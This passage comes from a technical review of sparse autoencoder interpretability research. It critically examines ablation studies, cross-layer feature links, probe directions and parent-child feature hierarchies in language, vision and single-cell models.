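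The last column shows how often the target token's rank stayed within about twice its original value. This rank is provisional, and comes from applying the model's output layer directly to the activations at the edited layer. Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope features "locally redundant" because the target tokens nearly always stayed within that range. But Llama 3.1 8B also had by far the largest median drop in the final score, so a stable rank at one layer is weak evidence that the model can do without the feature.

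The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average drop rose from 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter, while ablations in early layers caused more disruption to the layers that followed. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the largest average drop, 1.83 logits, was in layer 1, and the drops generally shrank over the second half of the network.

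The effect of ablating a feature can depend on the SAE, even when the model and token stay the same. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating a feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 logits with GemmaScope and 2.72 with BatchTopK. BatchTopK features also had larger effects across 627 matched pairs. The two families use different activation functions, but these don't seem to fully explain the gap. Among SAEs with the same layer and dictionary size, features from an SAE with GemmaScope's type of activation function had larger effects than those from an SAE that, like BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest activations.

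One weakness is that a feature whose direction resembles a token's embedding may affect that token's score whatever role the feature normally plays. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, using as controls the remaining features closest to the token's embedding. Single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers they checked. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, though, the controls lowered the score by 1.32 logits, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so similarity to the embedding may by itself account for much of the effect there.

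### When every ablation does damage

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, ablated single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in three layers of Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model that forecasts time series such as electricity data. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. This result seems to contradict the findings above.

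The controls don't rule out generic damage. Mishra replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, then compared the forecast error with the original error, so each measured effect includes the damage from the SAE's reconstruction error. In the last encoder layer, 200 features each raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be surprising if 200 features mattered equally. When Mishra removed all 200 cumulatively, the error only went from 3.59 to 3.58. Both results make sense if inserting the reconstruction raises the error by about 2.37 and removing the features has almost no effect. Mishra suggests instead that this layer is redundant and contains features that don't suit the test data. Measuring the error with the full reconstruction in place would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control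 and no ablations of random features.

The evidence from the middle encoder layer is stronger. Removing one feature there raised the error by 38.6, about thirty times the median for the layer, and removing 64 features cumulatively raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. A fixed increase in error from reconstruction can't explain such a wide range. Some features in Chronos probably do have large effects, but the count of 392 out of 392 doesn't establish that all of them do.

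### Features that track the truth and features that change the answer

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". The probe's direction in activation space separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and removing it flipped 18.1% of the answers. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, but this result doesn't show which SAE features carry that effect.

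The researchers ranked features by how closely their decoder directions align with the probe, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the True-minus-False score. The two top-200 lists had 22 features in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. They then ablated different sets of 16 features:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
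| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked high for both alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| The 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The size of the edit doesn't explain these differences. The 16 most aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the features that ranked high on both lists, but removing them mainly changed the probe's reading and flipped only about half as many answers.

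Alignment and gradient size both ignore how strongly a feature activates, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. Taking activation into account when selecting features raised the share of flipped answers to 17.6%, even though the researchers chose the set only by how well it reproduced the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Observational selection can therefore work well when it includes activation strength. The poor result for gradients is not evidence against attribution, because attribution multiplies the gradient by the change in activation.

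The comparison with random features is less informative than it looks because Tiwari and colleagues matched the random sets for size but not for how often or how strongly their features fire, and most features in an SAE are inactive on any given prompt. When they chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap between features high on both lists and features that only the probe ranked highly also narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5% of answers flipped. The ablation did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

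### Retraining the dictionary

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, starting each SAE from a different random initialization. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

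Removing the recurring features also increased the model's prediction error much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio meant to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details. But together, their directions filled a similar region of activation space in every SAE. Retraining seems to divide that region differently each time, so a feature can be missing from a retrained SAE even though the model still represents the same information.

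Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired features from separately trained SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated each feature and its partner on the same images and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first feature.

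The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the partners, so the matches are meaningful. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, only 50, 211 and 368, respectively, passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. The settings differ in several ways, including the number of features active at once, so the results don't show that depth makes features reproducible.

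Li also found a cheaper test, which compares what the two features add at the edited layer without running the rest of the model. The mismatch is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features have identical directions and equal strength, so $c=r=1$, but fire on somewhat different patches, with $\rho=0.8$. The mismatch is 0.4, which exceeds the limit of 0.25, so the test predicts that their ablations will have different effects. This rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the features' encoder and decoder directions was wrong for 57 to 86. It works well because it compares the exact vectors that the two ablations would subtract. It predicts whether two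 ablations will have the same effect, but not what that effect will be.

### Learned features and random ones

A high score on a test of SAE features means little if random features score just as well. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a transformer that models patients' disease histories. Its SAE left only 0.2% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 67% for random features. But the random features did better on some measures of how strongly features are associated with particular contexts.

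*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had restrictions on what training could change. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored close to ordinary SAEs on how well a language model could label its features (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on a causal editing test (0.73 compared with 0.72). The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

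This version was only partly random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component three-quarters as long as its original component. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, and with a frozen encoder it was 0.63. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Learning both parts of the SAE made a substantial difference on that scale. The frozen versions still scored above 0.5, perhaps because the test trains a mask to choose the most useful features from a dictionary of 73,728.

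The researchers also created synthetic data from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, mainly the most common, while explaining 71% of the variance. So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to test the benchmarks. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions that have random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and with an oracle that returns the true features. If a benchmark can't distinguish the oracle from the random and shuffled versions, a high score on it isn't evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

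## When features in successive layers are correlated, does one cause the other?

In 2024 Balcells and colleagues published an early map of links between features in successive layers and used ablation to check a sample of those links.

The researchers used SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, ran 10 million tokens of text through the model, and scored all of the roughly 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as firing if its activation reached at least 20% of its maximum. Even with 10 million tokens, most pairs had little data. Between layers 4 and 5, for example, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer.

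The four scores were Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does, and sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does. These two names are misleading because both scores come from runs without interventions. A necessity of 1 doesn't mean that ablating the earlier feature would stop the later one from firing.

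### Features carried forward

Some of the highest correlations in the graph come from signals that pass through a layer unchanged. For example, six features in layers 0 to 5 respond to panic, and each has a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the next. Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if its correlation with a feature in the next layer is at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer have no counterpart in the next, and the share reaches 80% in later layers.

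The residual stream explains why a passed-through feature produces a near-perfect correlation. Suppose the later SAE detects a feature by measuring the stream along a direction $e$. Since each layer adds its output $u_\ell$ to what was already there,

$$e\cdot h_\ell = e\cdot h_{\ell-1} + e\cdot u_\ell.$$

If the layer adds nothing along $e$, the second term is zero, and the two SAEs' features are correlated because they measure the same quantity.

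Ablating the earlier feature removes its direction from the stream, so the later SAE no longer detects it and the later feature stops activating. The effect is real, but it shows only that the stream stored the signal. To look for new computation, a researcher could ablate the earlier feature while holding $u_\ell$ at its original value. Any remaining drop in the later feature's activation comes from the stored signal, and the difference between that drop and the one under ordinary ablation comes from the layer's own response.

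One can also estimate the stored part from the weights, by multiplying the later SAE's encoder by the earlier SAE's decoder. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use this product but call it potential coupling, not an exact causal contribution, because it leaves out biases and the rule that lets only the strongest features fire. They train the features in each layer to predict those in the next, which makes some agreement between layers automatic, so they treat ablation and steering as their main independent evidence.

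Pass-through links can help find mislabelled features, whether or not one feature causes the other. Balcells and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical features with unrelated labels, and in many cases one of the labels was wrong. For example, a layer-3 feature labelled as names followed by a country or position actually responded to the letters "aur", as did its layer-4 counterpart.

### Apparent logic gates

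The Estonia feature, the apparent AND gate mentioned earlier, has a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of its two layer-1 partners. Both partners are therefore active on at least 99.8% of the tokens where it fires.

In a real AND gate, the Estonia feature would also fire whenever the other two fire together. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens and the two layer-1 features fire together on 5,000, many of them about Latvia. Necessity could still be perfect, but the supposed gate would give the wrong output on 4,000 of those 5,000 tokens. The necessity scores don't measure these errors. They also don't rule out a fork, in which an earlier signal for Estonia drives all three features.

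The evidence for the apparent OR gates has the opposite gap. One layer-0 feature is for organisations with "Life" in their names, and another is for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either fires, a layer-1 feature for "Life" almost always fires too. An OR gate also requires that the layer-1 feature not fire when neither layer-0 feature does, which this correlation doesn't establish.

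Ablation could distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. Removing either input turns off an AND gate. When both inputs to an OR gate are active, they are redundant, like the two routes described earlier, so the gate turns off only if both are removed. Balcells and colleagues ablated only one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that a redundant "sibling" feature would hide an effect.

### The ablation check

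For each similarity measure, they divided the range of scores into ten equal bins and drew ten random feature pairs per bin from each of the 11 pairs of layers, for a total of 1,100 feature pairs per measure. In each feature pair, they ablated the upstream feature, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature.

The average effect rose with all four measures, but its relationship with Jaccard was the weakest. This may be because Jaccard ranks a pair near the bottom when a rare feature strongly drives a common one.

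Balcells and colleagues conclude that the graph often points to causal relationships but "should primarily be considered correlational". The check supports that caution because it shows that higher-scoring pairs have larger effects on average, but not what share of the links above a given score are causal. Taking the absolute value also hides whether the upstream feature raises or lowers the downstream one. Passed-through features could account for part of the trend, since they should have both very high correlations and large ablation effects, and the results don't separate them from the rest.

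### Testing more links

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tested links between features that they had found by comparing decoder directions. For a target feature in Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the closest match in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They then removed an active match and checked whether the target stopped activating. Removing the closest match stopped the target from activating much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing one match weakened the target less when others were also active, which suggests that several sources often supply the same feature.

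A much larger test, by Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations. They wanted cases where a feature $s$ already in the residual stream and a feature $u$ in the next MLP's output together predict a feature $t$ after that MLP. They ran 20 million tokens through Pythia-160M and scored each triple by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)},$$

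which is high when $t$ is more active with both features present than their separate averages would suggest. Filtering reduced 199 million candidates to 262,735. The researchers then ablated $u$ on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active. In 38,125 triples, or 14.5%, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

So most of the proposed links did not have a strong effect, even though the filter had already favoured targets that the MLP as a whole changes. The 14.5% is hard to interpret further, because the paper reports no ablations of triples outside the filtered set. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds for a sparse feature. If a target fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 1, and a drop from 10 to 8 would count as strong. Finally, ablating $u$ alone tests whether $u$ affects $t$, but not whether the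 effect depends on $s$.

Similar directions were a good sign of a strong effect, but most strong effects occurred without them. When $u$ and $t$ had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70% of triples passed the test. But in 88% of the triples that passed, neither $s$ nor $u$ was that similar to $t$. This second percentage was 54% in a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, which covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

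### Shared targets in a single-cell model

Geneformer is a transformer whose input tokens are the genes active in a cell. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used SAEs with 4,608 features per layer, ablated 30 features at each of four layers, and recorded which features in later layers changed consistently across 200 cells. Of the features that responded to an ablation, 91–95% were also targets in a graph built from pointwise mutual information. Kendiukhov concludes that this agreement validates both methods.

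However, the two sets of links had no source features in common. A link consists of a source feature and a target feature, so the two sets shared no links. For example, if one graph links P to X and Q to Y, and the other links R to X and S to Y, the graphs have the same targets but no links in common.

The overlap in targets is also what chance would produce, because the PMI graph includes nearly every feature as a target. A companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), gives the number of live features in each layer, meaning those that fired at least once in a held-out sample. That allows a simple baseline:

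| Source and target layers | Live features that are PMI targets | Ablation targets that are PMI targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

For layers 0 and 5, ablation identified 1,113 targets. About 1,008 of these were also PMI targets, compared with about 998 expected in a random set of 1,113 live features. This difference is well within sampling variation, so it gives no evidence that co-activation predicts which features will respond to an ablation, let alone which source they will respond to.

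It isn't clear why the two analyses had no source features in common. The companion paper reports that 97.4–99.8% of source features fire together with at least one later feature more than eight times as often as chance, so nearly all of the ablated features should have had links in the full PMI graph. Kendiukhov explains that the ablation analysis selected its sources by biological annotation and the PMI analysis by co-activation frequency, so the comparison apparently used only part of the PMI graph.

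### What an edge-by-edge test needs

The data for a better comparison may already exist. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablates all 4,065 layer-5 features that fired often enough and finds 443,381 links to layer 11, about 2.4% of the possible pairs. The PMI graph covers the same two layers, but the paper doesn't compare the two sets of links.

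Someone making that comparison should first confirm the ablation links on new cells. The exhaustive study used 20 cells per feature and kept links with an average change of more than half a standard deviation, which is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. If one feature's effect on another had a random sign in each cell, roughly 4% of pairs would pass this threshold. The study also required more than 70% of cells to agree in sign, which would remove some of these pairs.

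The comparison also needs a baseline that accounts for hubs, which are features with unusually many links. If the PMI graph contains 5% of all possible links and is unrelated to the ablation graph, it should contain about 5% of the ablation links by chance. But if the same tenth of the target features receives half of the links in both graphs, the PMI graph contains 25% of the possible links to those targets and 2.8% of the rest, so the expected overlap is $\tfrac12(25\%)+\tfrac12(2.8\%)\approx14\%$. This could happen in Geneformer, where some layer-16 features responded to about 90 of the 120 features that Kendiukhov first ablated. A fair baseline would shuffle the links while preserving how many each source and each target has.

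Causal links also differ in sign. In the first Geneformer study, ablating the source lowered the target in about 80% of the links. Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory", but they mean that the source normally supports the target. In the other 20%, ablation raised the target, which means that the source normally suppresses it. A graph of features that fire together will tend to miss these suppressive links, because suppression makes the two features less likely to be active at once. The test should also include pairs with low co-activation scores, or it can't measure how many causal links the graph leaves out.

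A confirmed effect of a layer 5 feature on a layer 11 feature may still pass through features in between. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) uses a suitable test on groups of emotion features. It ablates an upstream group, then repeats the ablation while restoring a downstream group to its original values. If this recovers part of the lost emotion score, the downstream group was carrying part of the upstream group's effect. Comparison groups would help show that the result is specific to the proposed link. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares ablating selected feature sets with ablating matched random sets of the same size.

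Testing links that involve several source features requires ablating those features together, and the scale used to measure the effects can change the result. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three features, each set drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11, and measured effects as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The effect of ablating two features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three it was 0.59 times. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases with the number of features.

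Features that contribute independently could give almost the same numbers. The first tracing study divides by the standard deviation of the changes themselves. If the later one does too, then for two independent effects with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined change has mean $2\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2\mu/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)}{2\mu/\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71,$$

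and for three features it is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. A chain would also give a low ratio, because ablating its first feature already removes the effect of the later ones. True backups, as in an OR gate, would instead raise the ratio. Kendiukhov found a ratio above 1 in only 7 of 5,000 cases, but on this scale even fully additive effects would fall far short of 1. Measuring the raw change in the target's activation would avoid the problem.

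## Are parent and child features a real hierarchy?

When two features are in different layers, only the one in the earlier layer can influence the other. A parent and its child usually belong to one dictionary at a single layer, so ablating the parent does not change the child's activation, and "parent" must refer to something other than causal influence.

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for three different claims. The first is that the parent concept is more general than the child, as "weekday" is more general than "Monday". The second is that the weekday feature is active whenever the Monday feature is. The third is that the model relies on the weekday feature when it acts on the Monday feature, so the Monday feature has less effect when the weekday feature is missing. Researchers can settle the first claim without running the model and the second by counting activations, but they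 can test the third only by intervening on the model.

### False parents

The usual evidence for a hierarchy is activation coverage, the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active. If coverage exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the pair counts as parent and child.

*Tree SAE* describes two false parents in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. One fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no meaning the researchers could identify, yet it had perfect coverage of many narrower features with clear meanings. Chance alone would give coverage of about 20%. The architecture may explain the difference, because this dictionary was a Tree SAE, which silences a child whenever its assigned parent is silent. Any feature that training placed under the dense one would therefore have perfect coverage automatically. But the paper also reports a pair with unrelated meanings and coverage of about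 98% in a dictionary without this rule.

The other false parent fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children have narrower time-related meanings, including one for Monday, but a third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is also weakly active on these party names, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a *reconstruction condition*. The researchers train a linear probe to tell the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is

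$$S(p,c)=\min\big(d^*\!\cdot d_c,\; d^*\!\cdot d_p\big),$$

which is high only if the decoder directions of both parent and child point towards the concept. In their benchmark, a pair passes if both directions are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe. The dense feature came nowhere near this for its ten best-covered children, and the party feature scored much lower than the two children about time.

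Alignment can't replace coverage, though. A feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned slightly better with the Monday probe than the time feature did, presumably because "Monday" starts with the same letters. Both conditions are also observational. The researchers trained the probe on the child's own activations and did not change the parent's activation to test whether the model relies on it.

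### Absorption

Coverage can also miss a real hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and examined its activations on the word whose first letter it had to name.

In one layer-3 SAE, a feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word had taken over its role. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the S direction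 from the feature, ablating the remainder had no significant effect.

This happens because of the pressure for sparsity. Suppose 25 of every 100 tokens start with S, and 5 of those are "short". Let $g$ be the direction for initial S and $h$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE can give each direction its own feature, or it can give "short" a feature with the direction $(g+h)/\sqrt2$ and keep the S feature inactive on that word.

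| Per 100 tokens | Separate features | Parent absorbed into child |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the other 20 S words | 20 | 20 |
| Activations on "short" | 10 | 5 |
| Total activations | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of activation strengths | 30 | 27.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of the child by the parent | 100% | 0% |

Training favors the absorbed version because it is sparser and reconstructs the activations equally well. Absorption reduces coverage from 100% to zero, even though the model's activations don't change. When Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on synthetic data with these frequencies, it learned the absorbed version.

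Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which several narrower features replace a general one. For example, another SAE had one feature for words starting with lower-case "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". Split features are easy to describe, whereas absorption leaves a feature that looks general but has unpredictable gaps.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues collect words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the letter's main features. They use a multi-step form of attribution to estimate the effect of ablating each feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect aligns with the probe and its effect is at least 1 logit larger than the next largest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The method probably undercounts absorption because it excludes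 cases where several features take over together or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later token and ablations at the original word have little effect.

This method requires a labelled concept, which an auditor may not have. Another approach looks for two features that never fire together but affect the same features in a later SAE. In the example above, ablating the "short" feature should weaken later features for both $g$ and $h$. Ablating the S feature on other words should also weaken the later feature for $g$, and this shared effect would reveal the absorption. But if the later SAE has absorbed $g$ in the same way, the two ablations affect different features and the test misses the absorption. The test can also flag pairs without absorption, such as features for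 the tokens "Barack" and "Obama", which can't fire on the same token but may well have similar effects. In an early trial on Gemma 2 2B, the test did not reliably separate absorbed pairs from others.

### Building a hierarchy into the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, discourage absorption by changing the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the input by itself. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction from the first $m$ features as

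$$\hat x^{(m)}=\sum_{i\le m}a_i d_i+b.$$

In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the S feature. If that feature fires on "short", the small dictionary misses only $h$, and its squared error is 1. If the feature does not fire, the error is 2. With equal weight on the small and full dictionaries and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each activation, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, whereas without the small dictionary it does so at any positive $\lambda$.

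Matryoshka training pushes early features to be general, but it doesn't assign children to parents. Researchers still have to find the pairs afterwards, usually with a coverage-based measure. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method also doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

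A Tree SAE assigns parents explicitly. Features sit in two or more levels, and each feature below the top can fire only if its parent does:

$$a_c^*=\begin{cases}a_c & \text{if } a_p^*>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training requires the features from the top of the tree down to each level to reconstruct the input together. Every few thousand steps, it also moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a high accumulated loss per child. A feature's place in the tree can therefore reflect where the dictionary needed more capacity as well as what the feature means. *Tree SAE* acknowledges that some of the resulting parent-child pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

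A tree also allows only one parent per feature, although an appeal-court feature might belong under both "courts" and "appeals". In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) let each feature have any number of parents, including none. They score each set of parents by how often all of them fire with the child and how well their combined contribution matches the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, only 23% of the active features had a parent, and about a quarter of those had more than one.

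One feature for appellants in lawsuits had three parents, which responded to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. All three parents fired on 442 of the child's 484 active tokens. The child also fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was active. This reverse check was missing for the apparent AND gate for Estonia. Here it makes a chance association very unlikely, but it still only counts co-activations.

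Shen and colleagues compared methods by checking whether each relation predicted activations on new text, whether the child added to the reconstruction, and whether a language model judged the child's label to be a more specific case of the parent's. About 70% of their relations passed all three checks, compared with 41% for a graph built afterwards from an ordinary SAE and 19% for Tree SAE. The first two checks resemble the criteria they used to choose parents, which favours their method. On the language model's judgement alone, the gap between their method and the ordinary SAE was smaller, at 77% to 69% for features with one parent. Two methods that build in a tree scored 57% and 23% on the same measure.

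They also tested the methods on synthetic data with a known hierarchy. Their method recovered the correct parents for all 24 features, while Tree SAE recovered them for 8. The data follow *SynthSAEBench* (2026), in which a child's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The "true" hierarchy in such a test is a rule about when features fire, and no model uses the features.

### Hard and soft absorption in vision models

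Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose seven requirements for a hierarchy, which they illustrate with tennis:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature represents something a person can recognise. |
| Abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket". |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" all relate to tennis. |
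| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does. |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, "tennis" usually fires at least as strongly. |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, one of its children usually fires too. |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do. |

They measured the first three by comparing the images that activate each feature, and the other four from activations. They trained six types of SAE on three image encoders. For the types that don't specify parents, they linked features whose coverage, weighted by activation strength, was at least 0.9, so high activation implication in those graphs follows automatically from how they chose the links.

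Even an ordinary SAE contained plausible hierarchies. On CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, about a third of the SAE's features entered the graph, and children were usually more specific than their parents. But although parent and child activation strengths were positively correlated on average, many parents in every type of SAE fired *less* strongly as their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this *soft absorption*, to distinguish it from "hard" absorption, in which the parent stops firing.

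Soft absorption can change the effect of an ablation without changing coverage. Suppose an image always contains one unit of the general "tennis" direction, and each unit of the racket feature's activation supplies 0.3 of it. When the racket feature's activation is 1, 2 or 3, the tennis feature supplies the remaining 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1. Coverage is 100% in all three cases, but ablating the tennis feature removes 70% of the tennis direction in the first case and only 10% in the last.

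The Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption. One variant, which nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes, produced the only consistently deep hierarchies. Most of the difference in generality was between its top two levels, and many features further down were near-duplicates of their siblings. An SAE based on *matching pursuit* produced no graph at all on CLIP, although it was designed to find hierarchical features. Its features had almost no coverage between them, probably because it chooses them one at a time to explain what earlier ones left over, so once one feature has fired, a similar one has little left to explain.

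The most rigid architecture, H-SAE, has 361 general features with 16 children each. Parents and children consistently fired together, as the design requires, but the children were rarely more specific than their parents and often had no clear meaning. The same measure of specificity correctly ordered 94% of parent-child pairs in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, so a faulty measure is unlikely to explain why H-SAE's children were rarely more specific.

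### Is an imposed hierarchy evidence about the model?

The H-SAE result shows that perfect coverage can come from the dictionary's design. The method that Shen and colleagues use to reduce absorption makes the same point algebraically. For one parent, they split the child's direction into a part along the parent and a remainder, $d_c=\delta d_p+r$. Then

$$a_c d_c+a_p d_p=a_c r+(a_p+\delta a_c)\,d_p.$$

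The same activation vector can be described in two ways. In one, the child feature carries some of the parent's direction. In the other, the parent carries all of it and fires whenever the child does. Later layers would respond identically because the vector is the same, so whether a parent fires alongside its child is partly a choice about how to describe the activations. One update based on this idea reduced full absorption from 38.9% to 27.6% with almost no change in reconstruction.

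The gating rule in a Tree SAE doesn't guarantee that the children of a company-name feature will respond to kinds of company, so sensible groupings are some evidence about how the model's activations are arranged. Training the same architecture on activations from an untrained model would help show how much of the grouping comes from patterns in the text alone. Neither the groupings nor this comparison would establish that the child feature affects the model's computation through the parent.

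### A predicted threshold for absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when a sparse code should represent a whole family by its parent. In their model, a family has a shared direction $v$, and child $i$ has the direction $v+\alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is specific to that child and $\alpha$ sets how much children differ. The specific directions are at right angles to one another and to $v$. If $k$ children in the set $S$ are active, the activation is

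$$x=kv+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}r_i.$$

Using one feature per child reconstructs $x$ perfectly and costs $\lambda k$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ for one activation and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda\ge\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three. A single child has no threshold, because both options use one activation and only the child's feature avoids the error.

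Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only solution "absorption", but it is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In their "short" example, the child's feature carries the parent's direction and the parent's feature does not activate. This corresponds to Zhang and colleagues' solution with one feature per child. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the word has several meanings and that their theorem doesn't predict gaps in the parent's activation like the one at "short".

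The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. This check directly compared the loss under the two options, so close agreement was expected. SAEs trained on the synthetic data matched the formula's prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

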